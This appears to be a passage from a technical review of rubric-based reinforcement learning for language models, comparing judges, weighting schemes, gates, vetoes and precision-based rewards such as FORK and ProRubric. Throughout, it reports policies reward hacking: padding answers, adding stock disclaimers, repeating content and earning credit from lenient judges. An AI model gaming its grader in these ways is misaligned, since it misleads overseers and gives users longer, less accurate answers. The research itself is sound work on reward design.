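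An accurate judge doesn't always train the best policy. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions with five different judges. Four were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and estimate whether an answer meets a criterion. The fifth wrote out its verdicts in the usual way. GPT-4o graded all the final policies with the same rubrics.

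| Judge during training | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers (macro-F1) | Final policy's rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 0.232 |
| Probe, 0.6B model | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7B model | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4B model | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8B model | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8B model | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 8B probe agreed most closely with GPT-4o but produced the worst trained policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave most of the policy's answers rewards near the maximum, so GRPO had little difference between rewards to learn from. With identical rubrics and weights, the choice of judge changed the final score by 0.137.

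GPT-4o also labeled the probes' training data, which may have given them an advantage in the final grading. But in a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred answers from the policy trained with the 1.7B probe to those from the original model in 72 of 100 cases. The original model had no instruction tuning, so almost any sensible reward could have improved it considerably.

Real judges have several biases at once, so it is difficult to trace a policy's behavior to any one of them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) build known biases into the judge so they can see when a policy starts to exploit a bias and how easily the policy discovers it.

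### What the policy gains and loses with a better judge

The remaining decline in quality under GPT-OSS-120B is more relevant to rubric writers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained medical policy with the original model on 500 prompts. Their three stronger models judged each pair of answers with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

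In the ratings made without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The rubric scores improved, but very unevenly. The next table groups the criteria by what they ask for and shows the percentage of each group that answers satisfied before and after training.

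| The criterion asks for... | Share of total weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| The absence of something else | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

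The rate for safety disclaimers rose by 34.9 percentage points, while the rate for specific statements, which carry almost half of the weight, rose by only 12.5 points. Each category's contribution to the higher score is its rise multiplied by its weight, so disclaimers account for more than a fifth of the increase with 8.4% of the weight.

A likely reason is that one sentence about consulting a doctor satisfies a criterion on hundreds of prompts, while each prompt needs different facts. The policy can learn the sentence once, but it has to know the facts already, because a small model can't learn much new medicine from a reward. The policy's progress on a criterion therefore depends on how easy it is to learn as well as on the weight the expert gave it.

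Longer answers also contain more errors. When the policy's answers to a prompt satisfied more content criteria, they tended to make more factual claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect barely changed (−0.01), so the additional errors apparently came from making more claims. A coverage score doesn't penalize incorrect claims unless a criterion mentions them.

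There are two reasons to be careful with the 78.4%. First, the prompt for judging without a rubric tells the models to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That preference is reasonable, but it favors the original model's short answers. Second, the study never changed the weights or added penalties, and Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence on this point correlational. Gains in content went together with losses elsewhere, even with a strong judge. It would take another experiment to find out whether heavier weights on the last two rows of the table would have prevented those losses.

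### Larger weights for absence criteria

Ryu and colleagues ran that experiment in October 2026, in the study that introduced their reward, FORK. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same medical prompts and rubrics, with 16 answers per prompt and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge. The standard reward was *coverage*, the weighted share of the rubric's requirements that an answer meets.

Under this reward, the share of criteria that answers to the test prompts met rose from 20.3% to 35.3% for criteria that require content, but fell from 40.4% to 37.2% for criteria that require something to be absent. Average length grew from 2,432 characters to 9,195. When GPT-5.4 compared the answers without a rubric, the trained policy beat the original on only 3.1% of the prompts.

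Training capped each answer at about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 9,000 characters of English, so many answers had probably reached the limit. In one example, the policy answers a question about allergies and coughing, signs off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen, then starts again with additional notes, detailed information and medication guidance. It lists the same antihistamines several times and breaks off mid-sentence. In another, it correctly computes the work done by a force, then adds a verification step that contradicts the result.

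To test heavier weights, Ryu and colleagues had the judge identify the absence criteria while grading and give them new weights, never lower than the old ones. They instructed it to make the penalty for violating such a criterion at least as large as what the answer could gain by adding content. The judge could give the most important absence criteria several times the highest weight in the rubric.

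| Reward | Coverage | Win rate against the original | Length in characters | Win rate on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | | 2,432 | |
| Standard coverage | 35.7 | 3.1% | 9,195 | 7.1% |
| Larger weights for absence criteria | 36.4 | 8.5% | 9,106 | 6.3% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 | 18.5% |
| New criteria added during training | 38.7 | 10.6% | 8,736 | 22.1% |

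The larger weights barely shortened the answers. They raised the win rate by 5.4 percentage points on the test prompts and lowered it slightly on HealthBench prompts.

A policy trained on a weighted sum can raise its expected score by writing more, even when penalties are large. Suppose an extra sentence has a 5% chance of meeting another content criterion worth 5 points, and a 1% chance of committing a listed fault that deducts 8. On average the sentence gains 0.25 points and loses 0.08. Tripling the deduction raises the loss to 0.24, which is still less than the gain. These numbers are invented, but the chance of committing a listed fault is bound to be small when a rubric lists only one or two. If no criterion mentions repetition, a response that repeats its advice about antihistamines loses no points for it, however large the penalties.

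The experiment doesn't cleanly test heavy penalties, because the judge chose the new weights separately for each answer, partly based on the answer itself. Two answers might each earn 10 of 20 content points and avoid the same fault, originally worth 2 points, so that both score 12/22, or 0.55. If the judge raises the fault's weight to 4 for one answer and to 20 for the other, and the formula divides by the new total, they score 0.58 and 0.75. The policy then learns from a score difference that comes only from the weights. Fixed weights, set once per prompt by an expert, would avoid this problem and might work better.

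Ryu and colleagues also don't report how often the policy met the absence criteria in this run, so it is unclear whether it learned to avoid the listed faults and padded its answers anyway, or didn't learn to avoid them at all.

The last two rows of the table deal with missing criteria. The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They improved the win rate on HealthBench prompts but hardly changed it on the test prompts, probably because a single yes-or-no verdict on an answer of 8,000 characters is nearly always no. If all 16 answers fail a criterion, it contributes nothing to the update, so a policy that deletes half its padding gets no credit. Adding criteria at every step, by comparing the policy's current answers with the original model's, helped somewhat more, but the answers were still more than three times as long as the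 original ones.

### Scoring each sentence for precision

FORK measures the same two qualities sentence by sentence. Coverage resembles recall in search, the share of the wanted material that appears in the text. FORK adds precision, the share of the text that belongs there.

The judge first splits the answer into units of about one sentence and matches them to the criteria they help to meet. Each criterion has one unit of credit to distribute. If $K_j$ sentences address criterion $j$, each gets $1/K_j$, so repeating a point divides the credit and doesn't increase it. The total credit of sentence $i$ is

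$$c_i = \sum_{j} \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j},$$

where $m_{ji}$ is 1 if the sentence contributes to criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and the sum runs over criteria that at least one sentence addresses. The judge then sets a threshold for the answer, depending on how thinly the question allows credit to be spread. A sentence counts as necessary if its credit reaches the threshold. Separately, the judge decides whether the sentence is factually correct. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

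The reward combines precision and coverage in a weighted harmonic mean:

$$
r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{Prec}\cdot\text{Cov}}{\beta^2\,\text{Prec}+\text{Cov}} .
$$

With $\beta = 1$, precision and coverage count equally, and a larger $\beta$ gives coverage more influence. A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, which limits how much a high score on one can offset a low score on the other. When Ryu and colleagues used an ordinary average instead, the policy offset low coverage with high precision. Its precision reached 55.3, but its coverage was only 26.2, compared with 32.5 under the harmonic mean.

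The results were much better than with any change of weights.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate against the original | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | | 2,432 |
| Standard coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Larger weights for absence criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| FORK, simpler check for necessity | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

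On HealthBench prompts, FORK won 74.1% of the comparisons, with almost the same coverage as the standard reward (25.2 against 25.9). With $\beta = 1.25$, the policy met 34.9% of the criteria that require content to be present and 42.9% of those that require it to be absent. The second figure is higher than the original model's 40.4%, although FORK did not change the weights of those criteria.

The fourth row uses nearly the same two demands as the general criteria in the previous experiment, necessity and correctness, but the judge applies them to each sentence. The win rate was 4.3% when they were criteria for the whole answer and 44.0% when the score used the share of sentences that met them. Some of the difference comes from the harmonic mean, which gives precision far more influence than two criteria have in a long rubric. But the share of sentences also rises a little each time the policy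 removes some padding, so the policy can learn gradually.

In science, the win rate rose from 38.6% to 61.5%. This gain was smaller because the standard reward had done less damage there. On ResearchQA, a separate set of research questions, the win rate rose from 16.1% to 67.1%, but coverage fell from 64.4 to 58.9.

FORK didn't make the policy more accurate than the original model. GPT-5.4 rated the factual correctness of the policy's medical answers at 4.81 out of 7, compared with 4.90 before training and 3.77 under the standard reward. The answers won mainly because they were more complete and safer without the usual loss of accuracy. The precision term also depends on the judge's knowledge, and the training judge's verdicts on factual correctness had a correlation of only 0.70 with the majority verdicts of three frontier models.

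The win rates depend heavily on how the evaluator is prompted. The main results use the prompt from Mahmoud and colleagues, which favors short and accurate answers. With a different prompt, FORK's win rate rose to 84.8%. But two weaker variants of FORK, whose answers average about 6,700 characters, went from 20.7% to 88.6% and from 14.3% to 65.2%. The standard reward's 3.1% might also be much higher with another evaluator, although few readers would want an answer that starts over after signing off. Ryu and colleagues didn't report its win rate under the second prompt.

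Precision doesn't solve the aspirin problem either. Suppose each piece of advice in the fever answers takes one sentence. The two penalties don't count here, because FORK's coverage uses only positive weights.

| Answer | Coverage | Precision | FORK reward, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: urgent care only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| R2: everything except urgent care | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| R3: everything, plus aspirin | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
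| R4: fluids, aspirin and a blind dose | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| R5: empty | 0 | | 0 |
| Everything, no aspirin, 12 sentences of filler | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Every bad sentence counts the same, so R3 still beats R1, and twelve harmless sentences of filler lower the reward far more than one recommendation of aspirin. R4 now scores above an empty answer, which the physician's signed points had prevented. R1 and R2 still tie because coverage remains a weighted sum. FORK addresses padding and errors nobody listed, but an expert who considers one error worse than others still needs a weight or a rule for it.

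### Better weights for wanted content

Weights can still make a difference among the criteria a rubric includes. In their study of pairwise comparisons, Yang and colleagues trained three policies on prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers. The prompts, criteria and judge were the same in every run, so only the weights could produce a difference.

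The experiment used four sets of weights: equal weights, averages of weights that GPT-4.1 assigned directly several times, weights that count overlapping criteria less, and weights from comparing the criteria in pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which the policy answers general instructions and a judge compares each answer with a reference answer. These rates estimate how often the policy would win if the two answers were equally long.

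| Weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7 | 30.1 | 42.1 |
| Equal | 19.1 | 33.8 | 43.7 |
| Direct, averaged | 22.7 | 36.2 | 45.1 |
| Less weight for overlap | 20.4 | 36.5 | 45.8 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 23.5 | 37.7 | 46.4 |

Training Qwen2.5-7B with equal weights raised its score by 3.7 points over the original model, while comparison weights raised it by 7.6. Comparison weights also beat equal weights for all three policies on two other tests, BiGGen Bench and Arena-Hard.

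Better weights also seem to have made the policies less dependent on length. Without the length control, equal weights raised the 7B policy's win rate by 12.5 points, and comparison weights raised it by 15. With the control, only about 30% of the gain from equal weights remained, compared with about half of the gain from comparison weights. The other two policies show the same tendency. These results fit the idea that a policy can easily earn points on minor criteria by writing more, and that lowering the weight of those criteria reduces the reward for doing so.

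Not all of the improvement comes from judging importance correctly. The method that reduces overlap ignores importance, yet it achieved about 70% of the gain that comparison weights made over equal weights for the 7B policy, and 30% for the 3B policy. GPT-4.1 both chose the comparison weights and judged the final answers, so its own view of what matters may have favored those weights. But it also assigned the direct weights, which did worse on this test.

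These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that removing importance labels did no harm, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect. Gunjal and colleagues used medical prompts, graded the policies against physicians' rubrics, and probably let the judge form an overall rating, in which it could consider importance without labels. Yang and colleagues used everyday prompts and a plain sum, in which only the weights distinguish the judge's verdict on a heading from its verdict on a fact.

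The comparison study used no negative weights, and a criterion that forbids something awards points to an answer that complies. The study therefore supports careful weighting of wanted content but doesn't test how large deductions should be. The rubrics in both this study and FORK were also machine-written, so neither shows how much a policy would gain if a physician assigned urgent care 10 points instead of 5.

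## Enforcing must-have items

Better weights can improve a policy's answers, but they rarely make an item compulsory. Suppose a rubric writer wants every answer that meets a must-have item $m$ to score above every answer that misses it. In a sum, the weight of that item then has to exceed the weights of all the other criteria together:

$$w_m > \sum_{j \neq m} |w_j| .$$

In the fever rubric, the best answer without urgent care (criterion A) meets B, C and D and scores 10. The worst answer with urgent care also recommends aspirin and gives a blind dose, so it scores $w_A - 12$. To rank every answer with urgent care above every answer without it, A needs a weight of more than 22 points, but the scale stops at 10. In an average *MOREBENCH* rubric, the other criteria add up to about 49 points, and the scale stops at 3. The required weight rises whenever the expert adds another criterion.

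If the physician set the weight at 23, urgent care would be compulsory, but it would also offset almost any other fault. An answer that sends the baby to urgent care and also recommends aspirin and a blind dose would score 11, one point more than R2, which has no faults.

Such a weight also doesn't force the policy to get better at recommending urgent care, because training raises the average total. Suppose the policy could become 2 percentage points more likely to recommend urgent care, or 10 points more likely to meet each of B, C and D. The first change would add 0.46 points to the average total, and the second would add 1. A sum awards fixed points for each criterion however hard it is to meet, so a policy does best by meeting the easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes this argument about medical rubrics in general.

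### Gates and vetoes

A gate multiplies the whole score by zero when a must-have item fails. Yu and colleagues use one to train models that answer questions about images. Their rubrics label each criterion as essential or additional, and a judge or a program gives it a score $s_k$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = m \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad m = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any essential criterion scores below 0.5,} \\ 0 & \text{if two or more essential criteria score from 0.5 to just under 1,} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

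A second gate sets the reward to zero for answers that get stuck in repetition loops or mix languages. The rule for partial failures allows one half-right essential criterion but sets the reward to zero if there are two. If three essential criteria are worth 0.3 each and an additional one is worth 0.1, an otherwise perfect answer gets 0.85 with one half-right essential criterion. With two, it gets 0, while a plain sum would give 0.70.

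The method applies the gate after stretching each criterion's scores within the group, so whether an answer passes on a graded criterion can depend on the other answers in the group. If the threshold for stretching is 0.5 and a group's scores on an essential criterion run from 0.4 to 1, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.33 and the answer fails. The same answer could pass in a group without the 0.4 score.

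Benchmarks use gates too. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, gives zero if any mandatory criterion fails and otherwise

$$0.40 + 0.35\,\bar g + 0.25\,\bar\imath ,$$

where $\bar g$ and $\bar\imath$ are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that the answer meets. Its rationale is that a financial model with the wrong discount rate has negative value however well it reads. The 0.40 matters for answers like R1, which would get credit here for meeting the mandatory item but got none from the critical nodes of *Mind2Web 2*.

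A large enough deduction can also act as a gate. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, subtracts 1 for each failed mandatory criterion and replaces negative results with 0. Since the weighted score never exceeds 1, a single failure always reduces it to 0.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, use a veto for faults instead. They also train a model on questions about images, and half of its reward comes from the final answer and half from the rubric:

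$$R = v\,\bigl(0.5\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}}\bigr),$$

where $v$ is 0 if the judge confirms that the response has committed one of the listed pitfalls and 1 otherwise. A judge call that fails for technical reasons doesn't count as a confirmed pitfall. The veto covers only pitfalls. The instructions for writing these rubrics define an essential criterion as one without which the response is "functionally useless", yet missing it merely loses its share of the weighted sum.

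The strict criteria of Loye and colleagues have a narrower effect, because breaking one gives a penalty score to its branch rather than to the whole attempt. The effect on the overall score depends on the branch's weight. For harmful requests, choosing safe tools has a weight of 3, the final response 2.5 and tool inputs 0.5. If the penalty score is −1, the lowest score a branch can otherwise get, an agent that breaks a strict rule about choosing tools but does everything else perfectly scores 0 on the scale from −1 to 1. If the strict rule concerns tool inputs instead, the agent scores 0.83, so breaking the rule lowers its score only slightly.

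The table applies some of these rules to the fever answers. The last column puts the criteria into two groups, and each group counts only if the answer satisfies every criterion in it, as described below. One group contains urgent care and avoiding aspirin, and the other contains the remaining four criteria.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Gate on urgent care | Gate, plus veto for aspirin | Two groups |
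|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: urgent care only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| R2: everything except urgent care | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| R3: everything, plus aspirin | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.44 |
| R4: fluids, aspirin and a blind dose | −0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R5: empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything, without faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With both the gate and the veto, R1 is the only one of the five original answers with a positive reward. Its group-relative advantage rises from 0.68 to 2, and the other four get −0.5. But multiplying by zero also raises R4 from −0.45 to 0, which ties it with the empty answer, just as clipping does. If an answer fails the gate, a rubric with signed points can avoid this by capping its score at zero instead, which leaves negative scores unchanged.

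Nobody has shown that the strict rules in these three training methods work, because none of the experiments removes the rule and keeps everything else the same. Yu and colleagues compare their full method with a reward that only checks the final answer. The full method raises the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data, but it also adds partial credit, program checks and stretched scores. Tian and colleagues report an average on general and academic questions of 66.25 when the reward came from the answer alone, 67.74 with rubric points added, and 68.04 when the points also applied to particular parts of the response. They didn't test the rubric points without the veto. Loye and colleagues varied the branches and their weights but not the strict rule.

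One direct test of a gate during training found no effect. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), each reasoning step gets a weighted average of seven scores, but if its score for logic or factuality falls below 0.5, it gets only the lower of those two scores. The paper attributes the result to the rule still merging everything into one number before the policy learns from it. The total reward also counted the final outcome three times as heavily as the average step score, so a policy could fail the gate often and lose little reward.

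### Groups that count only when complete

ProRubric, the method proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, divides the whole rubric into a few groups. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, meaning that it has a wanted feature or avoids a fault. For a group $I_k$, the score and weight are

$$s_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_k W_k s_k}{\sum_k W_k} .$$

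A single failure brings the product to zero, so the group earns nothing. In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph before training, and the judge gives one verdict per paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the group whatever else the answer contains.

ProRubric awards a group's points only if an answer meets every item in that group, but it doesn't require the answer to pass any particular group. For someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the original rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. ProRubric turns them into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that fails the emergency group can still earn 75% of the reward, because the group scores are added up. An answer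 that urges immediate care but omits that the patient shouldn't eat or drink also fails that group, which seems harsh.

The scores therefore depend heavily on how the physician groups the criteria. If the physician instead grouped urgent care with the temperature threshold, and fluids with the other three criteria, R1 would score 0 because it completes neither group. R2 would score 0.53, more than any of the other four original answers.

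### What happened in medical training

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the medical prompts from *RubricHub*, whose machine-written rubrics usually have 20 to 30 criteria. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. They repeated every run with three random seeds. Doubao-mini judged the answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the finished policies on two measures.

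The first measure, coverage, is the HealthBench score on the criteria written for each conversation. The second, appropriateness, uses 34 HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. The training reward used neither set of criteria.

| Reward, Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
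| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped verbatim | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

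Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by 28.1 points, more than half. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of those points without losing any coverage. Its three runs scored 39.8, 36.2 and 34.5 on appropriateness, and the best weighted-sum run scored 28.4, so the difference is larger than the variation between seeds. With the 8B model, appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the weighted sum and 45.8 with ProRubric.

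In one test conversation, which resembles the fever rubric, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." A policy trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for the case, one of which warns against a wordy or indirect emergency referral. A ProRubric policy replied with 5,277 characters and met both.

Still, ProRubric ends far below the untrained model on appropriateness. In a second set of runs, the weighted-sum policy fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. The ProRubric policy was still at 50.3 by then but ended at 35.3, so grouping only delayed and reduced the decline. Appropriateness probably still fell because an answer can earn more by completing another group, which rewards adding material. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to prefer ProRubric to the untrained model, while GPT-5.6-luna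 preferred the untrained model in 80% of the pairs it decided.

Length alone can't explain the decline, because halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about a point. The researchers also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the policy's word choices move away from the original model's. At the strongest setting, the weighted sum scored 49.3 for appropriateness, but its coverage fell to 28.4, which means the policy had learned little. A medium setting worked better with ProRubric, which scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7.

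Of the controls, the overall score most weakens the case for strict rules. The judge read the same criteria but rated the whole answer from 1 to 10, with no product or gate, and the policy did as well as with ProRubric. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within groups also did about as well, at 36.3. None of these methods scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. The experiment therefore supports moving away from the plain sum more than it supports all-or-nothing groups. This is consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that an overall rating trains better policies than a weighted sum.

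Fine-tuning the 4B model on good example answers gave an appropriateness score of 66.3, higher than training with any of the rewards, and about the same HealthBench score as ProRubric. But it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, where ProRubric lost almost nothing.

These numbers also depend on the judgment of a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On HealthBench's own check, it agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65). It also wrote ProRubric's groups, so its judgments could have favored them, but groups written by another model gave a similar result. Two other judges also placed ProRubric between the weighted sum and the untrained model, though with smaller gaps.

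The result is weaker in science, where the judge used four general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and leaving out unhelpful material. Appropriateness fell by 11.2 points with the weighted sum and by 3.7 with ProRubric. Grouping the criteria without rewording them, giving one overall score and rewording the criteria individually each recovered at most 3.2 points. ProRubric's rewritten groups seem to have mattered more in science, whereas in medicine most of its advantage came from changing how the verdicts were combined.

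### Why heavier weights failed here

The reweighted run tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting items and duplicates no weight, and turned criteria that asked for needless tests into small penalties. Appropriateness didn't improve. But in experiments by Yang and colleagues, policies trained with weights from pairwise comparisons performed better than those trained with equal weights.

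The two experiments had different tasks and measures. Yang and colleagues trained on everyday requests and measured how often a judge preferred the whole answer, after correcting for length. A policy can do well on that test by focusing more on the main content of its answers. The medical experiment measured whether the answer got particular decisions right and stated them clearly, so a better balance among 30 criteria may not help if the referral is still hard to find in the answer.

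The weights also differed, because pairwise comparisons rank each prompt's criteria against one another, while the medical recipe applied the same multiplier to every criterion tagged as critical. Yang and colleagues also had more room for improvement because they started from equal weights, while the medical rubrics already had expert-style weights. In another setting, *Focal Reward* (2026) did better than fixed weights by shifting weight during training toward criteria that the policy still often missed.

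Tripling an item's weight is also far too small an increase to make it compulsory. In a rubric of 30 equally weighted criteria, about four are critical, and tripling their weights gives each of them control of about 9% of the reward. A critical criterion would need a weight of more than 20 just to outweigh the ordinary criteria. So the failed run shows that a moderate increase didn't help, but it doesn't establish the paper's broader claim that weights make no difference.

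Another run suggests that a heavy weight can help if it is on the right criterion. The researchers added a single criterion to the weighted sum, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It accounted for 17% to 33% of the reward, depending on the prompt. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with verbatim grouping, and coverage rose slightly. The comparison favors the added criterion because it asks for nearly the same things as the physician criteria. But the result suggests that part of the problem was a missing criterion, which changing the existing weights could not have fixed.

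### What strict rules cost

Strict rules produce many tied rewards. When the researchers merged each medical rubric into one all-or-nothing group of criteria, about two thirds of the sampled groups of answers had identical rewards and so gave the policy no training signal. This would be consistent with a pass rate of about 5% per answer, since all eight answers in a group would then fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. Appropriateness was still 36.9, but coverage was 33.5, lower than with several groups of criteria.

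*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) found the same problem with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Most answers got zero, and many groups of answers had no useful differences in reward. Using a sum over rubric criteria as the reward instead gave steadier progress and the best results on a broad test of knowledge.

Strict rules also give little credit for partial progress. If the policy meets each criterion independently with probability $p_i$, a small increase in $p_i$ raises the average ProRubric reward at the rate

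$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\; j \neq i} p_j .$$

In an all-or-nothing group of four equally weighted criteria, if the policy meets each of the other three 90% of the time, improving on the fourth raises the expected reward almost three times as much as it would if the criteria were summed. At 50% the gain is half as large as in a sum, and at 10% it is 0.4% as large. Grouping therefore strongly rewards a competent policy for meeting the remaining criterion, but gives a weak policy almost no reward for improving on just one.

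Gates also make the judge's mistakes do more damage. If the judge overlooks urgent care in a perfect fever answer, the score falls from 1 to 0.50 in the sum and to 0 with a gate. An average *MOREBENCH* rubric has seven or eight criteria with the top weight. If all of them became gates and the judge wrongly failed each one 5% of the time, about 30% of perfect answers would score 0. Even with a perfect judge, a policy that met each of seven such criteria 80% of the time would pass only one time in five. Experts therefore need to use gates more sparingly than they use the top weight in a sum. Lv and colleagues saw the effect of judging errors in practice when strict gates trained worse policies than a flat sum.

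The opposite mistake can let bad answers pass. Yu and colleagues tested their judge on responses designed to earn credit without giving the answer, and it wrongly gave credit in 18.0% of cases. When they replaced the program checks with the judge's own verdicts, this rose to 21.2%. *Bank-World* also uses programs to check its mandatory criteria where possible. If a program finds that a required action is missing, the criterion fails regardless of the judge's verdict.

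Even with a gate, training may reinforce a failing answer more than any other in its group. *FACES* (2026), a study of emotional support conversations, recalculated the rewards for 369 groups of answers. An answer with a critical failure had the highest advantage in 14.9% of the groups under a weighted sum and in 11.1% under a gated reward. The gate left high-risk answers with a small reward rather than exactly zero, which may explain much of the 11.1%. When all the answers in a group fail, dividing by the standard deviation turns tiny differences in reward into large advantages.

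### When a sum is the better choice

A sum suits questions where more correct content makes a better answer. On ResearchQA, where the rubrics reward broad coverage of a research topic, the 4B model scored 62.9 after training on the weighted sum and 61.1 with ProRubric, which tended to leave out minor cases. A sum also suits hard tasks that the policy almost never completes, such as replicating a whole paper in PaperBench.

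In the opposite case, the user gives several explicit constraints and expects the answer to satisfy all of them. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared three rewards for training a model to follow such instructions. The model scored 58.1 when only answers that met every criterion received any reward, 53.6 when the reward was the share of criteria met, and 55.7 with an equal mix of the two. The tests also required answers to meet every constraint, so the strict reward matched the goal, and the model presumably succeeded often enough during training to learn from it.

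Many expert rubrics contain both kinds of criteria. For agents that search the web, *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds rubric points only when the final answer is correct. If wrong answers also earned these points, some would get positive advantages in groups with few correct answers, and such groups are common early in training. For the fever question, a physician could make recommending urgent care and avoiding aspirin compulsory, then add up the points for everything else. If the policy almost never recommends urgent care at first, the developers could start by adding up the points for all the criteria and make those two compulsory once most groups contain some answers that meet both, though none of these experiments tried that order.

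## Testing a rubric's incentives before and during training

Before training starts, an expert can learn a lot about what a rubric rewards by scoring a few dozen answers chosen for the purpose. Reading the rubric carefully is a poor substitute. Aich and colleagues gave 540 rubrics to Claude Opus 4.8, having damaged 480 of them in one of eight ways, such as duplicating criteria or making them easy to game. Asked to name the defect or say there was none, the model was right 56.7% of the time. It recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, though some of the undamaged rubrics may have had real flaws.

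### Stress answers

The quickest check is to score deliberately bad answers with the same judge and formula as in training. Before scoring, the expert should write down where each answer ought to rank, because it is easy to find excuses for a strange score afterwards.

Three answers are enough for a first test of the fever rubric. The first is empty. The second lists every topic without giving any advice: "Infant fever: urgent care, temperature thresholds, fluids, taking a temperature." The third is R3, which has all the required content and also recommends aspirin.

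| Answer | Positive-sum | Min-max | Where the physician wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0.38 | Far below any useful answer |
| List of topics, strict judge | 0 | 0.38 | Level with the empty answer |
| List of topics, lenient judge | 1.00 | 1.00 | Level with the empty answer |
| R3: everything, plus aspirin | 0.60 | 0.75 | Below R1 (0.50 and 0.69) |

A judge that gives credit for a bare mention ranks the list above all five original answers. The physician can fix that by rewording the criteria or changing the judge. R3 is in the wrong place even with a perfect judge, so the rubric needs a larger deduction or a veto. If the task starts from a file, the unchanged file is the equivalent of an empty answer, and it would score around 50% on the spreadsheet benchmark MBABench-2.0.

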